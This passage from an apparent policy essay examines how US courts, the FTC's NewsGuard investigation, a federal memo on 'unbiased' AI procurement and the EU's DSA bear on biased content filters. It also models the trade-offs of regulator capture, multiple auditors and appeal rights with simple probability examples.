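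The First Amendment also limits what the government can demand of a filter. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Texas and Florida laws against removing or demoting posts, the Supreme Court's majority compared curating a feed to a newspaper's editorial choices and wrote that a state can't override those choices to get a better balance of views. But the Court sent both cases back to lower courts and did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a platform still makes an expressive choice if it leaves the decision to an AI model. Most of the filters described here either respond to users' behaviour or leave decisions to a model, so it is unclear how far the protection extends to them.

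Courts can also block disclosure rules under the First Amendment. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court blocked a California requirement that platforms report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A US law requiring risk reports like the DSA's would face the same objection.

### "Unbiased" AI for federal agencies

The government has more freedom when it is the customer. In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires LLMs that federal agencies buy to be truthful, neutral and nonpartisan. That December, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) turned these requirements into instructions for agencies. The memo exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless the White House budget office extends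 it.

Every new contract must make compliance a condition of payment, so that an agency can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Vendors must supply at least a usage policy, a summary of the model or its data, guides for users and a way to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask vendors to disclose the results of bias tests, system prompts and any changes made to comply with foreign laws, but they don't have to. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

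The neutrality principle forbids developers from intentionally building in partisan judgements, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. An openly partisan filter could therefore comply. Under that wording, a filter that unintentionally picked up its bias from training data could also comply, and much of the measured bias seems to arise this way. The memo also sets no test or threshold for neutrality. Each agency decides whether a vendor has violated the principle, under an order whose title refers to a complaint from one political side.

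None of this applies to filters that people buy for themselves. It may still affect those filters, because a company that adjusts a model for federal buyers could sell the same version to everyone.

### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law, has put much more direct pressure on a company that rates information. NewsGuard's customers include advertisers that want to avoid unreliable sites. In November 2024, Andrew Ferguson, who later became the FTC's chair, wrote that NewsGuard had led collusive boycotts to censor conservative and independent media. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* gives the sequence after that:

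- In May 2025, the FTC demanded records of NewsGuard's methods, communications and journalistic work since 2018. NewsGuard eventually produced more than 41,000 pages.
- In February 2026, NewsGuard sued, calling the demand unconstitutional retaliation.
- In April, the FTC settled with three large advertising agencies and dropped the demand, saying that it no longer needed the records.
- A judge then refused to block the FTC's actions for the time being, because NewsGuard hadn't shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed.

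The FTC has a serious argument. It alleges that the largest ad agencies agreed on a common "brand safety" standard, so that a site labelled as misinformation risked losing advertising from all of them. If that is true, one mistaken rating could cost an honest outlet most of its income, and advertisers couldn't avoid the mistake by hiring a different agency. *FTC Blasts NewsGuard's Bid To Block Investigation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the FTC denied in court that its investigation was retaliatory and said that NewsGuard had mischaracterised Ferguson's remarks.

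The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026) bars WPP's media agency from agreeing with competitors to avoid certain publishers, which is ordinary competition law. But it goes further and bars the agency, even acting alone, from relying on lists that sort publishers by political viewpoint, by whether their reporting counts as "misinformation", or by how well they follow a third party's journalistic standards. A client can still request such a list, but the agency can't offer that list to another client. The agency must also report how often publishers appear on clients' lists based on political ideology. The order lasts ten years.

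The FTC has limited what some of NewsGuard's most important potential customers can do with its ratings, but NewsGuard isn't a party to this order and remains free to publish them. Omnicom, which merged with another large agency, is under a similar order, and the FTC has since proposed one for Havas. According to the FTC's announcement, the vote to bring the April case was one to none, with the other commissioner recused.

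No court has decided whether NewsGuard's ratings are biased. WPP settled without admitting anything, and the judge approved the order without a trial on the facts. An audit comparing error rates for left-leaning and right-leaning outlets would have addressed the question of bias, but the order doesn't call for one.

In a similar case with the opposite result, a judge blocked an FTC demand for records from Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, in August 2025 after finding that the demand was probably retaliatory (Chen and Moore, 2025, *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*). An appeals court left the block in place that October (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, 2025). At the hearing on NewsGuard's appeal on October 6, 2026, judges pressed its lawyer on what harm the FTC had caused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*.

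### Who corrects the overseer?

Anyone with enough power to correct a biased filter can also bias a fair one. Whether the public should want such an overseer depends partly on how bad it would be to have none.

Supporters of regulation can point out that users can't see bias that shows up only in aggregate data, so competition won't reliably correct it. The operator holds most of the evidence and has little reason to share it. X promised researchers free access to public data only after it was fined. Without a regulator, the owner still has power over the filter. A regulator has to publish its reasons and defend them in court, as the Commission now must against X, whereas an owner can change a ranking weight overnight without explanation.

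Opponents can reply that users can leave a filter but not a regulator. A regulator may not even need to win in court to have an effect. NewsGuard, for example, spent months producing documents before any court had ruled. Powers also outlast the officials who asked for them. Republicans accused the Biden administration of pressing platforms to remove posts, though the Supreme Court found too little evidence of coercion to let that case proceed. In 2026, a court found that Trump's attorney general, Pam Bondi, had violated the First Amendment by demanding that platforms take down speech, according to Techdirt's *Court To Bondi* (2026). In Europe, X accused the Commission's investigators of partiality, a claim that the European Commission (2026) addresses in its decision.

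An overseer with power over every filter can reduce the average number of biased filters while making it more likely that all of them are biased. As a rough example, suppose there are five filters, each with an independent 20% chance of being biased against camp B. On average one is biased, and the chance that all five are is 1 in 3,125. Now add an overseer that removes this bias from every filter if it is honest but imposes it on every filter if a rival camp captures it, which has a 5% chance of happening. The average number of biased filters falls from 1 to 0.25, but the chance that camp B has no fair filter rises to 1 in 20, about 156 times as high.

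The overseer is the better choice for someone who cares mostly about the average, but not for someone who fears the worst case. This result depends heavily on the filters being independent. If all five run on the same LLM and share its bias, the chance that all five are biased is 20% even without the overseer, and adding the overseer improves both the average and the worst-case figure. So the case for public oversight gets stronger as fewer companies supply the models, as long as the overseer is unlikely to be captured.

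### Making capture harder

Lawmakers can reduce the risk by limiting what an overseer may decide. A process rule might require an operator to publish its false-flag rate for each camp and explain any gap. A captured regulator could do much more damage with a content rule, such as one requiring the operator to show more of camp B's posts. The Commission's decision against X was mostly about process, since it concerned a badge, an archive and data access. The DSA's risk rules are harder to classify. They require companies to reduce harm to civic discourse, and somebody has to judge what counts as harm and how much reduction is enough.

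Using several auditors makes it harder for any one of them to decide the result. If each of three auditors has a 10% chance of being captured by the same camp, and a finding needs two of them to agree, the camp has only a 2.8% chance of controlling the result. This works only if the auditors are independent. Three firms that all want the operator's business next year may make the same compromises, and so may three appointed by the same minister. Under the DSA, the company chooses and pays its auditor. Instead, each camp could nominate one auditor, the two could choose a third, and a levy on all large operators could fund the audits.

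Publishing the methods lets people who trust neither the operator nor the overseer repeat the test, but it doesn't prevent political attacks. *NewsGuard Technologies v. Federal Trade Commission* (Abufarha, 2026) summarises NewsGuard's complaint, in which the company describes its criteria as fully disclosed. The FTC pursued the company regardless. Still, published criteria help a court or a reader distinguish an objection to a particular rating from an objection to ratings in general.

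A right of appeal protects people whose posts a filter flags. Under the DSA, a platform that removes or demotes a post for breaking its rules must tell the author why and whether it used automation. The author has at least six months to complain, and the platform can't use software alone to decide the complaint. If the complaint fails, the author can go to an independent dispute body, though its decisions don't bind the platform. Meta agreed to make its complaint system easier to reach on Facebook and Instagram, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. No US federal law gives flagged authors a comparable general right.

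Appeals have limits even in Europe. A post that ranks low because a model predicts few replies hasn't broken any rule, so its author gets no notice and has nothing to appeal. A successful appeal can also come too late, such as when a platform restores an honest post about a vote a week after the vote takes place.

Appeals can even create a bias that the filter didn't have. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 10% of each camp's honest posts and every appeal against a wrong flag succeeds. If camp A appeals 60% of its wrong flags and camp B appeals only 20%, perhaps because camp A has a lawyer among its members, 4% of camp A's honest posts stay flagged, compared with 8% of camp B's. An operator can limit this by treating each successful appeal as evidence about the rule that caused the flag and rechecking other posts flagged under it, including those whose authors didn't appeal.
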